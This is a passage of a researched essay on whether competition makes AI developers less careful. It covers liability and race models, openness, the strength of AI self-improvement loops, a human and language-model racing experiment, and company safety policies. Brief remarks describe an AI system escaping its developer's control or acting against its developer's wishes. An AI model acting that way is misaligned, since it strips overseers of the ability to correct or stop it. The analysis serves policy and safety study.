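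Kapoor and Narayanan concede in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that attackers don't have to wait for institutions to adapt. They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm wherever it starts. Hospitals and power companies could use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems, and governments could improve screening of synthetic DNA orders. Automated tools that anyone could download have been better than people at finding software flaws for years, and they helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. But when internet worms first appeared, attackers briefly had a huge advantage, and teenagers brought down leading websites. Kapoor and Narayanan also call governments' efforts on resilience underwhelming, which is a problem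 for an argument that relies on institutions adapting in time.

Their more recent work makes the argument more conditional. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that the comparison with earlier technologies holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that keeps improving itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect people and organisations to set the pace of change, but think that institutions need serious reform. A critical reply, *AI is not normal technology*, objects that a gradual start does not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Slow adoption is good evidence against sudden mass unemployment, but weaker evidence against an accident at a developer or an attack by a small group, since neither requires the rest of the economy to change first.

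### Customers, courts and insurers

A company may have good commercial reasons to be careful even where adoption is fast. Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as an example. Waymo expanded cautiously and has the best safety record of the four companies they compare. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit after a fatal crash in 2018. Tesla faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. A careful firm can also raise the standard for others by showing that a safer product is practical. Rivals then find it harder to excuse their failures, and regulators have an example to copy.

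Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these differences in success. Four companies are too few to prove this. A regulator also had to take away Cruise's licence, so the case is better evidence for markets combined with regulators than for markets alone. Races to the bottom were common in clothing factories, meatpacking, steamboats and mining until regulation made companies bear the costs of poor safety.

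Social media recommendation algorithms, a form of AI, are a counterexample. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on them, although critics blamed them for many social harms. After a car crash, investigators can often trace the cause to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. But researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, so customers and courts have less evidence to act on.

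Markets therefore reward safety only if customers or regulators can recognise a safer product, someone can trace harm to its maker, and the maker has to pay for it. Customers can refuse to buy a dangerous car, but the pedestrians in Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's brake-fault example had no part in the purchase. Insurers could help by charging careful firms less, as long as they can tell which firms are careful. They can price car insurance from records of past accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes, so insurance seems better suited to frequent, moderate harms.

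Courts can make a company pay for harm to people who never bought its product. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) calculate how much liability would lead a single firm to release a product exactly when doing so is best for society. Suppose, for illustration, that a safe product earns the firm 1 and benefits customers by a further 3, while an unsafe one causes harm of 40. The right liability is the harm divided by the ratio of total benefit to profit. That ratio is (1 + 3)/1 = 4, so the liability is 40/4 = 10.

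| What the firm pays if the product is unsafe | Highest chance of harm at which it will release |
|---|---|
| 2, because it has nothing more to lose | 33% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 40 | 2% |

Society would want the release if the chance of harm were below 9 percent. If the firm had to pay for all the harm, it would be too cautious, because it keeps only a quarter of the benefit. The first row is more relevant to catastrophes, since no company could pay for damage on that scale. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, as a related exception, that a careless company's eventual failure is little consolation if the company might also destroy civilization.

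A careful firm's example may not be enough either. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan calculates what happens if one of three racing firms cuts its research to the level that a common rule would set. The other two cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of their compute, because each has a better chance of winning the prize and so more to lose in a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, only about 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would achieve. Gan's model leaves out rivals who copy good safety methods and regulators who require them, so it may understate the value of a good example.

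In the model, better safety research also would not stop the race. If the same safety effort produced knowledge 25 percent faster and firms kept their original pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63 percent. But firms would respond to the safer work by moving faster, so the chance would fall only to 66 percent. Rewards for safety can reduce the danger even if most of the pressure to move quickly remains.

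### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also lead firms to release their products earlier or later. Choi and colleagues model two firms that can each release a product now or test it and decide later. An early release shows whether the product is safe. If it is unsafe, it causes harm and the firm withdraws it. If it is safe, the firm keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives later.

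In this invented example, a safe product earns 100 per period for a firm with the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs its maker 900. When both firms release together, they split the gains and losses. Each product has an 11 percent chance of being unsafe, but because the firms use similar technology, the chance that both products are safe is 84 percent. Testing finds every fault. The table gives each firm's expected earnings over two periods, weighted equally.

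| Share of the market an early firm keeps | Both wait | Only one releases early | Both release early | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 47 each | 41 for the early firm, 43 for the other | 42 each | Both wait |
| 60% | 47 each | 45 for the early firm, 39 for the other | 42 each | Both wait or both release early |
| 70% | 47 each | 54 for the early firm, 30 for the other | 42 each | Both release early |

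The two firms always do best collectively by waiting, because they would learn everything they need to know from testing. If a firm that releases early keeps 70 percent of the market, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both release early. At 60 percent they are in a stag hunt, where each releases early only if it expects the other to. Similar technology makes early release more likely. If one firm's product is safe, the other's probably is too, so a firm with a safe product can expect a competitor worth getting ahead of.

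The opposite can happen when testing is less reliable and one firm can learn a great deal from the other's experience. Suppose now that the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, testing catches only 80 percent of unsafe ones, and an early firm keeps 60 percent of the market. If the chance of a fault is 12 percent, one firm releases early and expects to earn 33, while the other waits and expects 35. If the chance is 14 percent, neither wants to go first, because a firm that did so alone would expect only 12, while its rival would learn from the trial and expect 34. Both therefore wait and expect 20 each, although each would expect 23 if both released early.

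This second result could protect the public. Choi and colleagues call it insufficient entry when the firms earn less than they could by cooperating, but those earnings leave out most of the harm to everyone else. If that harm is very large and the two periods matter about equally, society is better off when both firms wait. However, the chance of a fault has to be in a middle range. When it is low, a rush is more likely, and when it is high enough, the firms would wait even if they were cooperating.

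This view assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more damage, and that its rival survives to learn from the mistake. Those assumptions may be reasonable for a faulty coding agent, but not for a system that escaped its developer's control, because there might be no chance to recover from the first failure and try again.

### Rivals as a check on power

Another defence of competition is that it limits the power any one company or government could gain from AI. If one of them controlled the only advanced systems, others would find it hard to resist its demands or correct its mistakes. With several developers, customers can leave one that abuses its position, and outsiders can use one company's AI to look for flaws in another's. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the concentration of power a bigger problem than AI accidents. They oppose attempts to restrict advanced AI to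 a few developers, partly because only those companies' researchers would have the access needed to study its safety. Products that depended on the same model would also share its flaws, much as worms in the 2000s could spread through the many computers that ran Microsoft Windows.

Governments that restrict AI could also gain too much power. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that controls on powerful models would have to become stricter as the models became cheaper to build. Officials might eventually decide which research people could publish. The American government once similarly restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations removed most of these restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption.

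Having several developers makes abuse harder, but it can also make a catastrophe more likely. In Gan's model, adding firms makes the race more dangerous, while a single firm would go no faster than firms under a common rule. On this measure, a monopoly is safest. But the model leaves out what a monopolist might do with its power, so it can't show whether the added safety would outweigh the added risk of abuse.

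Competition may not keep power divided for long. If the leader's models speed up its research more than its rivals' models speed up theirs, its lead could grow until nobody can challenge it. Choi and colleagues discuss this possibility and note that the rising cost of frontier models also limits how many developers the market can support. A race could then end with the single dominant company that competition was supposed to prevent. Competition also provides little protection against faults that rivals share, such as a training method that gives all their systems the same hidden flaw.

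A common rule could limit the speed of research without creating a cartel, because firms could still compete on price, reliability and service. Gan distinguishes such a rule from an agreement on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption from competition law would be harmless. Firms that meet to agree on safety limits could use the meetings to protect themselves from newcomers. The case for competition is therefore strongest against a merger or a government monopoly, and weaker against a limit that keeps several independent developers in business, provided that someone other than those developers controls the limit.

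### Publishing every finding

Openness might let several developers keep competing for customers without racing. In Gan's model, firms race because they want a lead and because each counts only its own share of the hazard it creates. If every firm published its capability findings at once, both reasons would disappear.

Suppose three firms publish everything immediately and build on the same findings. To arrive a month sooner, a firm has to do enough research to bring all three forward by a month. It gains no lead, and it faces the whole increase in hazard. Its only remaining reason to hurry is to get the same payoff sooner, so it accepts a delay whenever the industry would accept one under a common rule.

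Removing only the prize for speed would not slow the firms this much, because each would still ignore most of the danger it created. One firm could do most of the shared research and the others very little, since only the total matters. The model assumes that research costs a firm nothing apart from its effects on speed and danger. If research had other costs, each firm might leave more of it to the others. Even with full publication, the firms still ignore harm to anyone but themselves.

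Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this ideal. Firms may publish late, keep some research private, or reveal their findings to foreign rivals as well as domestic ones. By the model's formula, even a three-month head start raises a firm's odds against a rival by about 25 percent. Keeping research private gives a firm a reason to speed up again, because the firm can use everyone else's findings while withholding its own. Each firm would therefore want its rivals to publish more than it does, and someone would have to check that they all kept their promises. The model leaves out foreign rivals, so it doesn't measure how much the third problem would matter.

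Today's open releases are usually much more limited. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, but its developer may not reveal how the model was trained or what the company is working on next. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that public access trails the frontier by at most a few months, and developers are still racing. Choi and colleagues recommend public support for open models because these models give customers cheaper alternatives and so reduce the advantage of being first. They also want AI systems to be less similar to each other, which may conflict with supporting open models. If many companies build on the same few open models, their products will share more faults, which can make an early rush more likely in Choi and colleagues' model.

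Openness also gives dangerous capabilities to people outside the race. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models as a way to help defenders and spread power, but they accept that wide access could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend promoting openness cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course would be difficult after full publication because, although a company can stop releasing new findings, it cannot take back those others have already copied.

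## Whether the loops are strong enough to speed progress up by themselves

Whether a leading developer could pull away from its rivals depends largely on the strength of the research loop, in which AI systems help build their successors. If the loop is weak, a better model brings the next one a little sooner and the effect fades, but if it is strong enough, each gain leads to a larger one.

### A test for the research loop

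People use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from AI that writes some of its successor's code to AI research without humans. Cunningham and colleagues test instead for self-sustaining acceleration, which is AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or compute. Full automation of research would not guarantee this, because if each discovery is much harder than the last, even fully automated research could progress more and more slowly. That possibility weakens the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow.

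The test tracks algorithmic efficiency. A developer that doubles its algorithmic efficiency needs half as much compute to train a model of a given capability. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of about 700. Greater efficiency usually makes the next improvement harder to find. It also lets the developer train a more capable model on the same chips, and that model helps find further improvements.

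Suppose efficiency doubles while staff and compute stay the same. If the improvement made each month also doubles, efficiency keeps growing at the same percentage rate. If it more than doubles, that rate rises, and if it less than doubles, the rate falls.

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 percent change in one input, with other inputs held fixed. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and progress accelerates by itself when the total strength is above 1. For the research loop, the condition is:

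return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Research effort combines human work, AI work and the compute for experiments. The return to research is the percentage gain in efficiency that 1 percent more effort eventually brings, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

### Fifteen percent needed, nine percent found

Cunningham and colleagues apply rough numbers to this condition. They set the return to research at 1 because efficiency has about tripled each year, and research staff and compute have grown at about the same rate.

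They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI calculates from models' results on many benchmarks. The score rises by about 7 points each time training compute triples. If better algorithms help as much as extra compute does, and each point counts as an equal proportional step in capability, the elasticity is 6.5. The loop then sustains itself only if one more point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than 15 percent.

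The actual gain appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when nobody had shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which gives a loop strength of 0.56.

A loop of that strength still speeds progress up. If a developer increases its research effort by 1 percent, efficiency rises by 1 percent, the better models then add 0.56 percent, the improvements those models make lead to another 0.32 percent, and so on, totaling about 2.3 percent. Each round is smaller than the last, so progress would slow if the developer stopped adding people and chips. While it keeps adding them, it gets more than twice the progress it would get without the loop, which gives every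 rival a stronger reason to spend.

The result depends heavily on two uncertain inputs, yearly efficiency progress and the productivity gain. Estimates of the first range from threefold for the main stage of training to tenfold for the whole process. The table applies the same formula to both estimates and to a smaller productivity gain.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Loop strength if AI doubled productivity | Loop strength if AI quadrupled it |
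|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Tenfold | 0.59 | 1.18 |

The loop already sustains itself in the bottom right corner, but that combination is probably too generous. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would lower the return to research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

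Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers in a wider survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Faster engineers also speed up only part of the work. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training a model. If the fourfold gain applied only to that third, total research effort would rise by about 60 percent, or 3 percent per point.

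An average over 16 points could, however, hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average gain would still be 9 percent a point, but the gain over the last four would be 19 percent a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising.

Developers' spending provides a separate check on whether one more ECI point could raise total research effort by 15 percent. Estimates from 2023 imply that one more point is worth about as much to a developer as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of its AI researchers. If developers divide their budgets sensibly, an input's share of spending shows how much it contributes to research. For one point to raise total effort by 15 percent, the cost of running AI researchers would have to be at least half of all research spending using the 30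 percent estimate, and all of it using the 15 percent estimate. No developer publishes this share, but it is probably still well below half.

This evidence makes a self-sustaining loop unlikely at the time of the measurements, but not by a wide margin. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, writing for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

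### What full automation would change

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the return to research in three areas of AI. These are all above 1, but they are compatible with a loop strength of 0.56 because Chan and colleagues ask what would happen after AI had taken over all AI research.

At present, doubling efficiency raises the ECI score by about 4.5 points. Each point raises research effort by 9 percent, so the doubling raises it by a little under 50 percent. With full automation, the same doubling would let a developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, raising research effort by 100 percent. The loop can therefore get stronger as research is automated, even if the return to research stays the same.

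| Return to research | Loop strength with AI's present contribution | Loop strength with full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.68 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.07 | 1.9 |

The comparison is rough, because Cunningham and colleagues' return covers all research inputs while the other two estimates cover only labour.

The automated workforce could also be very large. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million.

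Chan and colleagues average the estimates for the three areas to calculate how fast progress could accelerate. Efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months. After full automation, each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the one before, so the next would take 3.4 months and the ninth about two weeks. After 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is today.

These figures are very uncertain. For two of the three areas, the 90 percent range for the return extends below 1, where progress would slow down even with full automation. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have depended on that growth and would not continue on a fixed stock of chips. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, so they may be too low.

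The calculation also implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their monthly output. Economists usually assume that it less than doubles output, because researchers duplicate one another's work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls this the stepping-on-toes effect. This difference matters far less than the size of the return. If doubling the researchers only doubled their output, and the return stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

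### Adding money and hardware

So far the test has held compute fixed. In practice better models also bring in money, which pays for more compute and data. Cunningham and colleagues add these economic loops to the condition:

research loop + income spent on training compute and data + income spent on compute for research > 1

Each term is again a product of elasticities. The middle term multiplies how strongly income responds to capability by how strongly capability responds to more training compute and data. No single loop has to reach 1 for progress to accelerate. If the research loop had a strength of 0.56 and the two economic loops had strengths of 0.3 and 0.2 (invented figures), the total would be 1.06, which is enough.

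The condition can be applied to a whole economy or to one company, but the evidence differs greatly between the two. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, so the economic terms are probably still small for the whole economy. A developer's income responds much more to better models, but the economic loops are still slower than the research loop.

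Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several fields of research that make one another more productive in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Better software can help design chips, for example, and better chips can run more automated researchers. Higher output also pays for more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to explosive growth within six years. Output in the model becomes infinite at a definite date, which in the real world can only mean very fast growth until something the model leaves out limits it.

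Because the figure is only 5 percent, robots would not have to take over factories and laboratories first. However, the simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, and the six years do not include the time needed to achieve this. Davidson and colleagues find that hard-to-automate tasks do not prevent explosive growth if automation of other tasks advances fast enough.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration alone. The software loop, the fastest of the three, has the lowest chance, at about 50 percent, compared with 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. These odds are judgements that draw on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, two of Davidson's co-authors, so they are not independent support for the simulation.

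### What the laboratories have measured

Developers' own tests show that models do very well at some research tasks and badly at others. Cunningham and colleagues summarise results from recent system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Models generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but their success rates on complex debugging problems are low. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

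This unevenness limits how much faster research can go. Even if agents instantly did half of all research work, the other half would take as long as before, so research would go at most twice as fast. If agents did 90 percent, it could go up to ten times as fast. Most of the acceleration could therefore come late, when agents take over the last difficult tasks.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) reports that the lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, since an agent can write many lines to do what a careful engineer does in a few. A more informative measure compares how well Claude models and human researchers chose what to try next. Claude models released in 2025 chose better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos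 Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Making these choices is part of research taste, which many expected to be among the last things AI would learn.

Anthropic's September update added the measure of work done with only high-level supervision, which had reached 26 percent by August. All these series are rising quickly, but none shows how much faster efficiency improves when a developer adopts a better model, which the test requires.

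### Where the gains could run out

AI agents doing research may run out of easy improvements sooner than people do. METR tested agents on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train quickly. Human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. The agents' first improvements cost much less, but further gains almost stopped once spending reached the low thousands of dollars per run. This result comes from one run on one small model, and a newer agent might keep improving for longer.

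Commentators who accept that automation is coming still disagree about how many improvements remain. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* starts from Amodei's claim that developers make training about four times as efficient each year. Automated researchers might raise the yearly gain to 40 times if easy improvements are plentiful, or to only 8 or 4.8 times if human researchers were already finding most of them.

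Testing new ideas also takes compute. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software research could not sustain acceleration on a fixed stock of chips. Small experiments can be misleading, because some algorithms help only at large scale. A developer might discover a method that needs a hundred times its present compute to work well, and would gain nothing from the method until it had more chips.

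This problem may be less serious than past experience suggests. Developers had little reason to look for methods that made the best use of small machines while compute was growing quickly, but automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have a strong reason to do so. They could also get better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments, which developers can already do to some extent.

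Data could also limit progress. After 2028, the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, however, models can generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that work. This method also suits AI research, because an agent can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster. In biology, an attempt may take months of laboratory work. AI could therefore become extremely good at improving AI while improving more slowly elsewhere.

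The time each round takes also limits the loops. Ord illustrates this with a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But a training run can take three months or more. If every round took at least three months, only five doublings would fit into four years, making computers 32 times as fast.

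Ord shows that growth cannot become infinite at a definite date unless the time for each round shrinks towards zero, however large the gain from each round. This is a good reason not to take the singularity in Davidson and colleagues' simulation literally, but it is much less reassuring about speed. In the example, four more doublings would follow in the fifth year, for a total gain of 512 times. Developers can also shorten the rounds by improving a model after its main training, or by giving it better tools, without training a new one.

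Some accelerations would end because AI helped with only part of the process. Suppose training has two steps that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times cheaper would reduce the total from $100 million to $55 million, and making it free would reduce the total only to $50 million. Progress would be rapid for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and consider it likely.

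### Forecasts and the measurements that would test them

In August 2025, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave a median 8 percent chance. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues point out that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continued, by mid-2028 AI could complete research projects lasting several months.

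Some AI researchers take the prospect of self-accelerating progress seriously enough to want restraint. When OpenAI described in September how AI was accelerating its research, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

AI could replace every researcher by 2028 and progress could still slow afterwards if the return to research were below 1. Forecasts of automation suggest that the table's full-automation column may soon apply, but they are weaker evidence about which row is right.

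More data alone may not produce agreement. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts mostly fell into two camps. Those who expected rapid progress thought better tools would soon fix each failure, while those who expected a plateau saw each success as a sign that AI was automating the easy tasks first. Some expected people to keep finding new kinds of work that AI could not yet do, so research might go very fast with humans still central to it.

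A randomised trial would test both camps' expectations more rigorously. A developer could give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, with the same staff and compute, and measure how much each group improved training efficiency. Repeating this with each new model would show whether the gain per ECI point was approaching the 15 percent threshold. If the gain rose past the threshold and stayed above it as the easy improvements ran out, the case for a plateau would be much weaker. A rise followed by a fall would look like a growth spurt.

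Developers would also have to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, because the threshold depends on that figure. With tenfold yearly progress and everything else unchanged, the threshold would be about 7 percent instead of 15. They could also report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers, and measure efficiency on small and large training runs to show how much progress depends on scale.

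To find out whether experiments are a bottleneck, a company could randomly vary the number of researchers and amount of compute each team receives. This would be expensive, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheap alternative of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone achieved little, millions of AI systems doing research would spend much of their time waiting for compute.

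Most of this information exists only inside the companies. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting laws either do not adequately cover developers' use of AI in their own research or do not specify what developers must measure. Since developers use new models internally before releasing them, a strong research loop could run for some time before outsiders noticed.

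## Whether competition makes developers less careful

The race models assume that developers give up some safety to stay ahead of a rival. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people behave this way. They paired online volunteers, told each to play a company developing a new technology, and had them choose between safe and unsafe development in each round.

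### People in a race

A safe move takes a company one step forward, and an unsafe move takes it 1.5 steps. The unsafe move also earns more right away. Each company earns 1 per round if both play safe and 2 if both play unsafe. If only one plays unsafe, it earns 2.4 and its rival earns 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, and tied players split it.

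At the end, a winner (or a player who ties) may suffer a setback and lose everything it earned. The chance of this is the share of its moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a cap of 60 percent, a winner that played unsafe half the time has a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

Of 471 recruits, 340 finished. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely under the 90 percent cap than under the 60 percent one, and that people's attitudes to gambling would predict how often they played unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The two groups differed by only about 3 percent of a standard deviation. A third group, which the researchers added later with a cap of 10 percent, played unsafe more often than the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One figure caption gives the opposite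 direction, but the effect sizes and the discussion agree on this one.)

The rules make even a small lead very valuable, so people who seem indifferent to a danger of 90 percent may not be. The table shows a player's expected earnings, calculated from the rules, in a nine-round race against a rival that always plays safe.

| Player's moves | Cap of 10% | Cap of 60% | Cap of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
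| Nine safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Eight safe, one unsafe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Nine unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

A single unsafe move is enough to win the whole prize, and even under the highest cap it carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback. The cap therefore has little effect on the decision to play unsafe once, even though it strongly affects a player who always does. If both players make one unsafe move, they tie again and can expect 54 each under the highest cap, less than the 59 each would get if both stayed safe.

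The strongest predictor of an unsafe move was the rival's previous move. If a player who just played safe has a 50 percent chance of playing unsafe next when the rival also played safe, that chance rises to about 65 percent when the rival played unsafe. This result is exploratory and depends on the method. In a regression that allows some pairs to be consistently more reckless than others, the chance rises only to 57 percent, and the effect narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent reaction to the rival may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

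The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, being one step further behind raised a 50 percent chance of an unsafe move to about 57 percent. This effect was barely significant, and not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. After making an unsafe move, however, players were more inclined to make another if they were ahead. The rules also give a trailing player an unusual reason to gamble, because the loser never faces the setback and unsafe moves therefore carry no penalty unless that player catches up.

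The setback hits only the player who took the risks, whereas a real AI catastrophe would also harm others. The study therefore tests how the fear of losing affects people's choices, but not how they act when their risks could harm others. Every participant also had a rival and the same prize to win. Because no group played alone, the study can't show how much less careful competition made people.

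### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) tested seven language models on the same game. Over the first five rounds, people had played unsafe 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. The other three, all Gemini models, ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

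People also differed from one another much more than copies of the same model did. Pham and colleagues used a clustering program to sort the opening rounds into eleven common patterns, and found all eleven among the human players. Every run by Claude Opus 5 fell into two of these patterns, both of which began with each side making a safe move. If competing companies all took advice from one model, they could therefore be unusually cautious or unusually reckless, depending on the model.

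The models also reacted to different things. The rival's last move best predicted the choices of both people and Claude Sonnet 5, while the player's position in the race best predicted GPT-5-nano's. Claude Opus 5 responded mainly to the cap on risk, playing unsafe almost every time when the cap was low and almost never when it was high. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but no single factor predicted its choices well.

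A short instruction could outweigh all of this. In some races, the prompt described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The earlier study measured people's own attitudes to risk before play and found that they had almost no relation to what people did.

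A model may make a sensible-looking move without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues checked this most thoroughly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time and got the expected payoff right only 17 percent of the time. The seven may do better, but their results come from one game with particular prompts, so they are weak evidence of how the models would advise a real company.

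### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Some AI developers have written down how they might respond to a careless competitor. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published policies on the safeguards they will require as their models become more dangerous. The policies of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic take rivals into account in different ways.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, says the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework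 as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

These conditions limit how far OpenAI could follow a rival, but they still leave the least careful company with a good deal of influence. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, and OpenAI's scored 80. If a rival released a dangerous system with safeguards at 40, OpenAI could lower its own to 45 and still be more protective than the rival, provided it judged that the overall risk had barely changed. A second rival at 20 could then justify another cut.

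In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (April 2026), Google reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk of misuse if similar models with few safeguards are already public. This makes sense for a model that might help someone build a weapon, because that person could use one of the other models anyway. It makes much less sense for a system that might act against its developer's wishes, because a rival's dangerous system does not make Google's any safer. Google's rules for releasing models with that kind of risk do not mention rivals' weak safeguards, but its rules on protecting models from theft allow it to accept the same level of security that other companies use for similar models.

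Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, makes some promises about "highly capable" models that depend on its competitors. These are roughly models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. If no competitor is close behind, Anthropic promises to delay such a model until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, but only while it keeps a significant lead. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety and Anthropic's precautions fall short of theirs.

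Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the most dangerous situation in the race models. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in such cases too, but it doesn't commit to doing so. It explains that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

### Commitments that developers changed

Anthropic publishes a record of changes to its policy, so readers can compare each change with the company's stated reasons. In October 2024, it lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months of improvements to six, while keeping a separate trigger for large increases in effective compute. It said the shorter interval had pushed staff to run frequent tests instead of better ones. A company under competitive pressure would also want fewer assessments, but the stated reason is a good one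 even without competition.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that its next security standard had to stop. It put that standard into effect the same month. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. The timing is also consistent with a company struggling to meet the standard.

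Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The largest change came in February 2026, when Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it could not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own. In return, it added public safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

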